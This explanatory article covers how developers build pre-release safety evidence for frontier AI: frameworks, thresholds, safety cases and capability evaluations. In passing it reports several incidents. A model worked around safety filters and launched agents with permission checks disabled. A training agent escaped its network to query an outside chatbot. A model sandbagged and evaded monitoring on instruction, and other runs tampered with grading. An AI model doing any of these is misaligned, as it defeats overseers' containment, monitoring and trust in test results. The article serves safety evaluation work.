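# Safety evidence before an AI model's release, and how release schedules affect it

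## What a safety claim before release is

A safety claim is a developer's statement that an AI model, used in a given way, poses no more than a stated level of risk. Developers usually make such claims when they release a frontier model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Most large developers now follow roughly the same process. They test for a short list of dangerous abilities, compare the results with limits they set beforehand, and publish a report with the model.

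A safety claim usually allows for some remaining risk. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic judged the risk of a chemical or biological catastrophe "low, but still not negligible", even with its protections in place. It also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour from very low to low. It attributed the change to incidents during cybersecurity tests that had made it less certain.

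### From training to release

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with two different sets of protections. Anthropic pretrained the model on public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models, then post-trained it to be an assistant. During training, Anthropic saved checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model, and tested several of them. It also kept a helpful-only version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Testers need this version because a model that refuses a virology question scores zero even if it could have answered correctly.

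Before the model's public release, Anthropic's staff used it every day for research and engineering. This stage, called internal deployment, produces evidence that prepared tests cannot. Anthropic gave that daily experience the most weight when it concluded that the model could not replace its researchers. Through monitoring, it also caught the model working around safety filters and, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, starting helper agents with permission checks switched off.

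But internal deployment also exposes the company to the model, which by then is acting on real systems. A safety claim made only at public release comes too late for anything that goes wrong during internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, therefore divides a model's life into research in sealed environments, internal deployment with alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two months earlier, went further and argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence.

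Anthropic made its final judgement on the release candidate, the version it intended to ship, and on the trend across the snapshots before it. Outside testers often see an earlier version. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested an early snapshot of the next version, Mythos 5.2, and dated its observations 23 September. Anthropic released the model 47 days later, on 9 November.

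The developer decides whether to release. Anthropic treats outside testers' findings as one input to its launch decisions. Its policy requires higher approval only in particular cases. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what already exists, including other companies' models.

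A developer can release the same model in different forms to different users. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone, with strict limits on biology and cybersecurity, and reserved Mythos 5.1, with looser limits, for vetted people and organisations. It kept this arrangement for the next version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The two products have identical weights (the numbers that training produces) but still need separate safety claims, because they have different users and allow different uses.

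### Frameworks and thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve had published one by December 2025. Anthropic (2026) still called its policy voluntary when it announced version 3 in February, although California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

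Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. To set a threshold, the developer works out with specialists how a harm could occur, and then which model ability would enable it. The thresholds most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

Next come the tests. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body, describes three common methods, which demand increasing effort:

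- A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks, the developer may stop there.
- A bottleneck assessment picks out a skill that experts believe would-be attackers lack, such as laboratory technique, and checks whether the model can supply it.
- A threat simulation has people attempt a safe imitation of a whole series of steps, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success is the uplift.

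The result is then supposed to trigger a fixed response. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the threshold. The company could also deploy a model that had passed the threshold if the required safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment confirmed that it did not need stronger ones. Under OpenAI's rules, a model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

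OpenAI reached that second level in 2026. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, the company rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. It judged that, with suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security holes and work out attacks on them in a wide range of well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction. The rating meant Astra needed stronger safeguards.

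The weak point in this process is deciding whether test scores meet a threshold, because frameworks mostly define thresholds in prose ("significantly help", "dramatic acceleration"). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these reports at length, complained about this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but wanted to know what score would have crossed it.

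Even a numerical threshold can leave room for dispute about whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic argued that Mythos 5.1 stayed below its threshold for automated research partly because the company had seen no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked back at the models Anthropic had in mid-July, using extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By November Mowshowitz was citing a METR estimate that AI had sped up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3, and rejected the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 was still below the threshold. That estimate is too uncertain to show whether the true factor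 is above or below two.

### Cannot, prevented, would not

A developer who claims that a model will not help create a biological weapon can mean one of three things: the model is unable to help, it is able to help but safeguards stop people from getting that help, or it is able to help and nothing stops it, but it still does not. Each claim needs its own evidence, and good evidence for one can provide no support for another.

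Anthropic made the first kind of claim, that a model is unable to do something, about CB-2, the higher of its two biology thresholds. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the few world-class specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. To support a claim of inability, testers must try hard to get the model to succeed and still fail. Anthropic had experts rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which indicates that the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert rated it equal to a world-leading specialist.

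Other results from the same tests were less reassuring. In one exercise, five teams, each pairing biologists with experts in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the general microbiologists' plans, and one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. On a task of predicting how genetic sequences behave, one of the model's runs beat the best score among 57 skilled people.

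Anthropic's conclusion therefore rests mainly on the failures its experts described. The model rarely had new ideas, went along with weak plans until somebody challenged it, and sometimes misreported what earlier studies had found. These are reasonable grounds, but they are judgements, and they come partly from a helpful-only snapshot that Anthropic suspects had somewhat worse versions of these faults than the released model. Anthropic accepted that this modestly lowered its confidence. A sound inability claim has the advantage of breadth because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, a model's lack of skill remains an obstacle even when everybody has the model.

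For the lower threshold, CB-1, Anthropic now claims that safeguards prevent the harm, rather than that the model is unable to cause it. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon, including one that is already known. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable, and the company assumes, as a precaution, that the model has crossed the threshold. The safeguards it lists are filters that check conversations as they happen, access controls, rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, plans for a quick response when someone gets past the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights.

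The relevant evidence for that claim is how often the filters miss a dangerous exchange, how long a determined attacker needs to get through, and whether the company notices. More biology tests would add little. Such evidence also holds only for one way of using the model. For a vetted laboratory exempt from the biology filters, unlike for the general public, the safety claim depends on the vetting. A thief who copied the weights would face no filters.

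Once a safeguard is in place, Anthropic may spend less time determining whether the model has crossed the threshold. This is sensible, but it makes the safety claim depend more on the safeguard.

The third claim, about conduct, is that a model running experiments in a biology laboratory as an autonomous agent would not start dangerous work on its own initiative, even if it knew enough to do harm and no filter was monitoring it. The evidence has to come from observing what the model does across many situations, above all those in which it has reason to think nobody is looking. Tests of its knowledge and attacks on the filters don't bear on this claim. Refusal training is hard to classify because developers count it as a safeguard, but it works by changing the model's conduct.

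In an automated audit of this sort, which was not limited to biology, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, and went along with human misuse somewhat more readily. Good average results are also limited evidence of safety, because a fault in 0.01% of outputs still occurs a hundred times in every million, and a single case could matter. Mythos 5.1 was also among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what its written reasoning reveals and at finishing hidden side tasks undetected, which makes a clean record less reliable as evidence of good behavior.

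Unlike a claim about filters, a claim about a model's conduct also applies to other products that use the same weights. When Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, for example, it had measured a low level of misbehaviour in Mythos 5 and expected a similar level in Fable 5 because the underlying model was the same.

The three claims also depend on one another. A test can show that a model is unable to do something only if the model was trying, so every claim of inability includes a small claim about the model's conduct. Anthropic found that even its helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks, but judged the effect too small to change its conclusions. As models pass more thresholds, developers can no longer claim inability, the easiest of the three to test, and must rely on the other two claims.

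### From model card to release report

The document that carries these claims grew out of the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short summary to accompany a machine-learning model, with details of how well it performed. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) count the model card among the earliest formats of its kind and explain why it no longer suffices. Its guidance predates general-purpose models. It has a place for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety tests or risk assessments, and it does not require developers to link each ability they report to the benchmark, prompts and scoring used to measure it.

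Developers still publish release reports, which they call model cards or system cards, but the reports have outgrown the original format. Anthropic's report for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, with sections on catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, misuse, and the model's conduct and welfare. Practice varies among other developers. When Dhar and colleagues filled in their own proposed template for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model, they had to enter "N.A" for both safety tests and outside risk assessments.

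Anthropic now makes its safety claims in two documents. A system card comes with each release and covers what the new model changes. A risk report covers all the company's models and appears on its own schedule, under rules in a chapter of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July. The system card for Mythos 5.1 therefore relies on the August risk report for part of its argument, including the claim that AI had not doubled the company's pace of research. Anthropic removed many of the measurements behind that claim from the public version because it considers them sensitive.

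## How evidence is joined into a safety case

A release report can run to hundreds of pages without explaining how its results support its conclusion. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 40% of the questions on a test of laboratory skills in virology. To judge whether the model is safe to release, a reader would also need information that more test scores would not provide: what score would be dangerous, whether a lack of those skills is what stops attackers, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and who will be able to use the model.

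A safety case is an attempt to close those gaps in writing. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts:

- The objective is the outcome the developer has to show. In their example, the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million per year.
- The argument is a set of claims that, if they are all true, mean the model meets the objective.
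- The evidence is whatever supports those claims, such as test results and expert interviews, along with an account of how the developer obtained it.
- The scope is the setting in which the argument holds: which version of the model, which users, which safeguards and for how long.

The objective has to concern an outcome rather than a process, because a model might still be dangerous even if the developer shows that it ran the best available tests. Buhl and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer, so a model counts as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

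A safety case is more demanding than a check against a frontier safety framework. A framework applies to all of a company's models, while a safety case applies to one model and must also defend the framework's thresholds. If a developer shows only that a model stayed below the biology threshold, it has not explained why models below that threshold are safe enough.

### Origins in the nuclear industry

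Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following set design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push companies to examine how their own systems might fail, which safety cases require them to do.

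British regulations from 1992 require safety cases for offshore energy installations. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing claims and evidence as a diagram.

This history explains why the idea appeals to AI researchers, but it is weak evidence that the method works. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical research on whether safety cases are effective, although most practitioners think they are. Critics say that an adequate case is very hard to write and to review, so a safety case can give false assurance.

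### A worked example

A hypothetical developer wants to offer a new model to anyone with a free account. The top claim in its safety case is that the model does not materially help a novice attacker make a biological weapon.

The developer has to define those terms before it runs any tests. It defines a novice as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology and no specialist training. It counts help as material if the share of novices who complete a safe imitation of the work is more than five percentage points higher with access to the model than with only the internet. The claim covers one version of the weights, in the company's own products, for one year. The developer wants to claim that the model is unable to help, so the claim has to hold with the filters switched off.

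Four sub-claims support the top claim:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Novices fail mainly because they lack laboratory skill. | Interviews with specialists; studies of past attempts | Future attackers will use known routes. | A specialist identifies a route that needs little laboratory skill. |
| 2. The model cannot make up for that lack. | A score of 40% on the laboratory test, where specialists had set the danger line at 60%; a trial in which 5 of 50 novices succeeded with the model and 4 of 50 without it | The test and the imitation are about as hard as the real work. | A larger trial finds a big difference between the groups. |
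| 3. The testers brought out the model's full ability. | Records of the prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training they used on a helpful-only version | Attackers will not find much better methods. | An outside tester raises the score sharply with a better method. |
| 4. The model will not become much more helpful during the year. | A forecast based on how much earlier models gained from new tools | Nobody steals and retrains the weights. | A new tool takes the score past the danger line. |

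The argument is the reasoning that connects the rows. If novices fail because they lack laboratory skill, and the model cannot supply that skill even when skilled people use it, then giving novices the model should not make them much more likely to succeed. The conclusion follows only if each sub-claim is true.

Safety engineers call a finding that would break one of these links a defeater. Some defeaters show that a claim is false, as a trial that found a large uplift would. Others, such as a finding that elicitation was weak, remove the reason for believing the claim, though it may still be true.

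Suppose the testers asked each question once and gave the model no tools. The 40% score would still be accurate, and the specialists would still be right about where novices fail, but a single attempt sets only a lower limit on the model's ability, so the score wouldn't show that the model can't do much better. If the trial's participants had no training in how to use the model, their result could also understate what it can do. The score and the trial would then share a weakness and not be independent support, and a third test run in the same way would add almost nothing.

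At this point nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. The developer still can't release it based on this case, because the developer has to show that the model is safe.

Suppose an outside tester then lets the model try each question ten times and check its own work, and the score rises to 70%. The developer has lost its main evidence that the model can't cause the harm. It could still argue that its filters prevent the harm, but that claim needs different evidence, so the developer would have to write a new safety case rather than add a paragraph about filters to the old one.

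Buhl and colleagues sketched a larger inability case of this kind for a trillion-parameter model. They broke the top claim into capability "red lines" and listed the evidence that the model crossed none of them, including the evaluation script and a report by outside red-teamers. They did not claim that a case like theirs would be sound or sufficient, even for near-future systems.

### Objections and replies

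The developer that writes a safety case usually wants to release the model, and its staff know which conclusion it hopes for. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead.

The usual remedy is independent review. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, such as a board or a regulator. An explicit argument helps the reviewer, who can challenge one step at a time. METR did something similar with Anthropic's claims about automated research, accepting the conclusion about risk but doubting a claim used to support it. METR would have had much less to dispute if Anthropic had only listed its results.

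Review inside a company is weaker because the people running the business may be able to overrule the reviewers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce also examine models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Outside review requires skilled reviewers, and Buhl and colleagues list this capacity among the things that developers and regulators still have to build.

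Judging how much confidence a safety case deserves is also very hard. The trial in the worked example cannot rule out the five-point rise that the developer had defined as material, even though the observed rise was only two points, from 8% of novices succeeding without the model to 10% with it. Each group had only 50 people, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points lower with the model to 13 points higher. Ruling out a five-point rise would take roughly 250 people in each group, even if both groups did equally well.

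All four sub-claims have to be true for the safety case to hold. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 66%. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

Doubts of this size can put the overall risk far above a target of one in ten million. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong, and a model released on a wrong argument carries a yearly risk of one in 10,000, the overall yearly risk is at least one in 100,000. That is a hundred times the target, however small the risk would be if the argument were right.

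Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from other industries may not transfer to frontier AI, but point out that safety engineers also use qualitative arguments. British practice requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever is responsible for a risk keeps reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain, then records the remaining risk and decides whether to accept it. This makes someone accountable for the judgement, but the standard is harder to apply to a possible global catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the severity of such an event appears to be infinite, in which case almost no precaution would count as disproportionate.

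A company can also decide to release a model before it writes the safety case. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision managers have already made. Another criticism, from Bowen and colleagues, is that a developer needs only one compelling case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues think this misreads the British military standards that Bowen and colleagues cite, because engineers keep reassessing military equipment until it goes out of service.

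One proposal is to start the safety case when development starts and keep it up to date. Buhl and colleagues include an expiry condition in their sketch of a safety case. It allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and tools, and for some further training. Once the model exceeds those margins, the developer has to write a new case.

Updating a safety case helps with changes after release, but it doesn't stop a company from writing the case backwards from the conclusion it wants. Recording the pass marks and the defeaters before the results come in protects better against this. If the imaginary developer's specialists recorded the danger line as 60% in March, a reviewer can see whether anyone moved it in May.

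### What current AI safety cases lack

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues mainly complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without much of the method. They object most to how late the work begins. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Engineers also test aircraft before release, but they base their confidence on decisions made throughout the design as well as on test flights. For an AI model, the equivalent evidence would include training choices, such as whether to remove material about weapons from the data.

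This is slightly at odds with Buhl and colleagues' emphasis on outcomes, since a record of careful decisions is still a record of a process. AI developers also understand much less well than aircraft engineers why a design choice makes their product safer. But evidence from development can strengthen a safety case where tests are weakest. If the imaginary developer could show that it had kept detailed virology out of the training data, a low score would be less likely to result from poor prompting, and the case would depend less on the sub-claim about elicitation.

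Feakins and colleagues also want a proper analysis of hazards, or potential sources of harm. Clymer and colleagues, whose 2024 framework is the basis for much later work, look for catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. But a model with wrongly specified goals has the same fault whether the resulting harm is small or enormous, and it is unclear when that fault should count as a hazard, or who should decide. Frontier AI developers don't yet have an international standard from which to derive detailed safety requirements, as carmakers do.

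Some AI safety cases, like a list of test scores, lack an argument linking the evidence to the claim it is meant to support. In the diagram for one published example on cyberattacks, the evidence sits directly under the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel attack, with no step to explain why that evidence is enough.

Feakins and colleagues offer an alternative that starts from the goal that a frontier system does not lead to a catastrophe. They break this down into two hazardous events: the model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it is deceptively aligned, meaning it only appears to share its developers' aims. For each event, they set out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Their evidence comes from published research rather than the records of a single model, so the example is more useful as a layout than as proof that a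 developer could complete a safety case.

### How developers use safety cases

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes a procedure that partly serves as a safety case. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, gives the details. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before public release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

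The argument for safety changes from stage to stage. During research it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because OpenAI does not yet rely on a model's good conduct alone to prevent harm. Internal deployment gives the model access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI first tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some of these tests replay records of staff using Codex, the company's programming assistant. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, including automated attacks, and reviews the alerts from internal deployment. Its most capable models also undergo outside testing.

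A safety case for the research stage needs at least three sub-claims: the environment contains the model, monitoring detects any escape, and staff can stop the model in time. An incident on 20 September showed that the first can be false. According to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI agent in training used a fault in the environment's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

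OpenAI paused its most advanced training while it investigated, and added two independent layers of blocking. Its systems now stop a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet, and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These changes address the sub-claims that failed. But OpenAI had already begun tightening its containment after a more serious escape in July, and this incident still happened. That is a reason to be cautious about any claim that containment is now sound.

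In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of capability. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for safety cases.

The public sees only some of this material. OpenAI publishes its capability and safety results in system cards. It also investigates safeguard failures, including harmless ones, and discloses them when it considers disclosure possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. These reports give outsiders a valuable source of defeaters (reasons to doubt a safety case), but OpenAI chooses which reports to release.

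OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company assesses risks under Californian and European rules. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a public document about specific legal obligations, and says that the company's Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond the law.

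Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also included safety cases in their frameworks. Much of the published work consists of sketches and templates. In 2024, Anthropic released three sketches of components for a future safety case. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have written other sketches, including one of an argument that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. In its risk reports, Anthropic applies this kind of reasoning to models already in use, though outsiders cannot check all of it from the public versions.

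## Measuring what a model can do

A claim that a model cannot cause a particular harm rests on a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model has a skill that would make serious harm more likely.

Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help a criminal with little technical training break into a hospital's computer network. The steps below follow the Frontier Model Forum's guide, which draws mainly on the practice of the Forum's member companies.

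### From a threat to a score

The developer begins with a threat model, an account of how an attack would unfold and where the attacker would probably fail. Its specialists might conclude from past attacks that most unskilled attackers can read about a known weakness but can't turn it into a working attack on an unfamiliar system. If something else is actually holding attackers back, the model could fail every task in the evaluation and still help them. An attacker might also combine two models with different strengths, but evaluations usually test one model at a time.

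The developer then collects tasks that require the missing skill. In cybersecurity these are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A program can mark them in seconds, but they cover only part of what a real attack involves. Suppose the developer collects 40 such tasks.

The answers to test tasks should not be in the model's training data, because a model that has memorised a solution will look more skilled than it is. METR keeps about 85% of its main set of software tasks private for this reason. In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) reported that most models' results barely changed when it left out the public tasks, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%. METR attributed the drop to the model's high, seemingly legitimate scores on one group of public tasks.

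The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff do this. They connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and work through many steps, and adjust the setup on a small set of practice tasks. Then they run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, for about 1,000 runs in all. Keeping the two sets apart stops the testers from tuning the setup to the tasks used to measure the model.

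A model can sometimes score points on a test without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the program that marks it. METR looks for these "reward hacks" with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs. It also checks whether the model ran out of its allowance of text. Testers' mistakes can also make scores wrong. According to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 19 days after release because it had set up the test incorrectly.

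The developer also needs a human baseline, since a score of 25% could be poor or alarming depending on how people do on the same tasks. METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years' experience, to attempt its tasks with generally the same instructions and tools as the model. The same score would mean something different if the baseline came from students, or from experts without internet access.

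Finally, the developer compares the score with a threshold for dangerous capability. It can base the threshold on expert performance, on results from a more realistic trial, or on specialists' judgement with a margin for error. Suppose trainees who later completed a supervised practice attack had solved about 35% of the 40 tasks, so the developer sets the threshold at 35%.

### Why a low score may mean little

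A high score shows that the model has the skill if the scoring was sound, but a low score shows that the model lacks it only if the elicitation was strong.

Refusals are the most obvious problem in measuring what a model can do, so developers test a helpful-only model, sometimes with extra training in the dangerous subject. Attackers with few resources can often get around refusals by rewording a request or by cheaply retraining a model whose weights they have, so refusals are weak evidence of what attackers could eventually extract. A separate test measures how well the safeguards hold.

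Tools can also raise a score sharply. A model with a command line can try something, read the error message and fix the mistake, while a model that can only write text has to produce a whole attack without testing any of it.

Repeated attempts also help, though less than a simple calculation predicts. If a model had the same chance *p* of solving any task on each try, and the tries were independent, its chance of solving a task at least once in *k* tries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an overview of the model's launch, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) on its first attempt and 68.7% within four. The formula gives 96% for four attempts. Sol fell short of that because some tasks were beyond its ability, and more tries at those achieved little.

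Whether testers should count a model's best result from several attempts depends on the attacker. A criminal can run ten versions of an attack and keep the one that works. Someone following a laboratory plan may need weeks to discover that it was wrong, so a set of ten plans with only one good one is worth much less to them.

Elicitation has no natural end point. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match the effort and techniques that an attacker could realistically use, so one model might need different tests for a lone criminal and for a state. Testers should also examine the failures. If the model failed eight of the 40 tasks because a tool crashed, those eight results don't measure its ability.

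A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag and evade monitoring, the model avoided detection. Because Astra was following instructions, this isn't evidence that it held back in its real capability tests. But it does mean that sandbagging can't be ruled out just because the model's written reasoning shows no sign of it. Whether a model would recognise a test and hold back without being told to is a question about its conduct rather than its capabilities.

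### What 10 out of 40 can establish

Suppose the elicitation was good and the model solved 10 of the 40 tasks, or 25%. The developer's danger line is 35%, so the model appears safely below it.

But the 40 tasks are a sample of all the systems an intruder might face, and another 40 would have given a somewhat different score. The usual estimate of this sampling error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.25 × 0.75/40), or about 6.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that amount on each side of the 25% score, from roughly 12% to 38%.

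The threshold lies inside the interval, so the result doesn't establish whether the model is above or below it. A model that could solve exactly 35% of all such tasks would still score 10 or fewer out of 40 about one time in eight. Since the developer carries the burden of proof, it can't count this result as a pass.

A score of 8 out of 40 (20%) would have been low enough, with an interval from about 8% to 32%. A score of 25% would also have been low enough if the evaluation had about 75 tasks. Many evaluations of long and difficult work have far fewer than 75 tasks because each one is expensive to build.

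Running the model six times on each of the 40 tasks would produce 240 results, but they would not be independent, because attempts at the same task tend to come out the same way. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra runs measure the model's performance on these 40 tasks more precisely, but they add little information about other systems. Putting 240 into the formula would therefore wrongly shrink the interval to between 20% and 30%, comfortably below the danger line.

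The interval also accounts only for sampling error. If the testers had used a poor scaffold, the true figure could be well above 38%. Readers can't judge this if a developer publishes only the score, which is one reason for STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting such tests.

### Benchmarks, agent tasks and uplift trials

The hospital example used short exercises that a program can grade. A developer could instead give the model long projects to complete alone, or measure how much the model helps real people.

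| Design | Cost | Time | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Low once the questions exist | Often hours or days | Good for comparing models and for early warning; only an indirect sign of real danger |
| Long agent tasks | High, mainly for building tasks and paying people to attempt them | One to two weeks per model at METR, after much longer preparation | Better evidence of what a model can finish alone; weaker for untidy work that a program cannot mark |
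| Randomised uplift trial | Highest, with participants, staff and often a laboratory | Months | The most direct evidence of what a model adds to people's abilities; often too small to detect modest effects |

Of all evaluations, developers run benchmarks most often because they can repeat them throughout training. Their weakness is that they become saturated, meaning that leading models score so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. On a version dated June to August 2026, Astra scored 39%. The newer tasks may be harder, or the older ones may have been too familiar, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Either way, a developer that had kept only the older test could not have measured further progress.

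A saturated benchmark can no longer support a claim that a model is unable to do something. A high score on it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous either, since the real task may be much harder than the test.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best public example of an uplift trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 participants access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The developers' safety filters were off.

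Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that imitated the practical work biosecurity experts worry about. They had 39 four-hour sessions and worked without protocols or help from other people. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. This difference could easily be due to chance. The true success rate with a model could be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without one to 2.6 times that rate.

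So few people finished that the main result could not have shown a modest benefit, but other measures suggest there was one. On one of the more basic tasks, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. A higher share of the model group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered.

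These findings are hard to reconcile with benchmark results. By 2025, leading models already outscored experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting. A developer with only those scores might have expected novices with a model to do far better than novices without one.

Some of the gap probably comes from manual skill, which a written test doesn't measure. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. The participants were also ordinary users rather than expert testers. They had four hours of training in using the models, and many struggled to get accurate answers from them. On one task, both the models and their users seem to have failed. The models often recommended the wrong materials, so the participants who used them ordered sooner but were no more likely to order correctly.

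The trial is therefore fair evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about a model released in late 2026. Developers already had newer models when the paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. A determined attacker could also practise for longer than eight weeks.

Researchers can save time by leaving out laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had 57 novices work on eight sets of computer-based problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, while 47 with programming experience typically completed one longer task each. This design tests whether novices can get useful answers from a model, which a benchmark can't do. But it doesn't test the physical work that gave Active Site's participants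 so much trouble.

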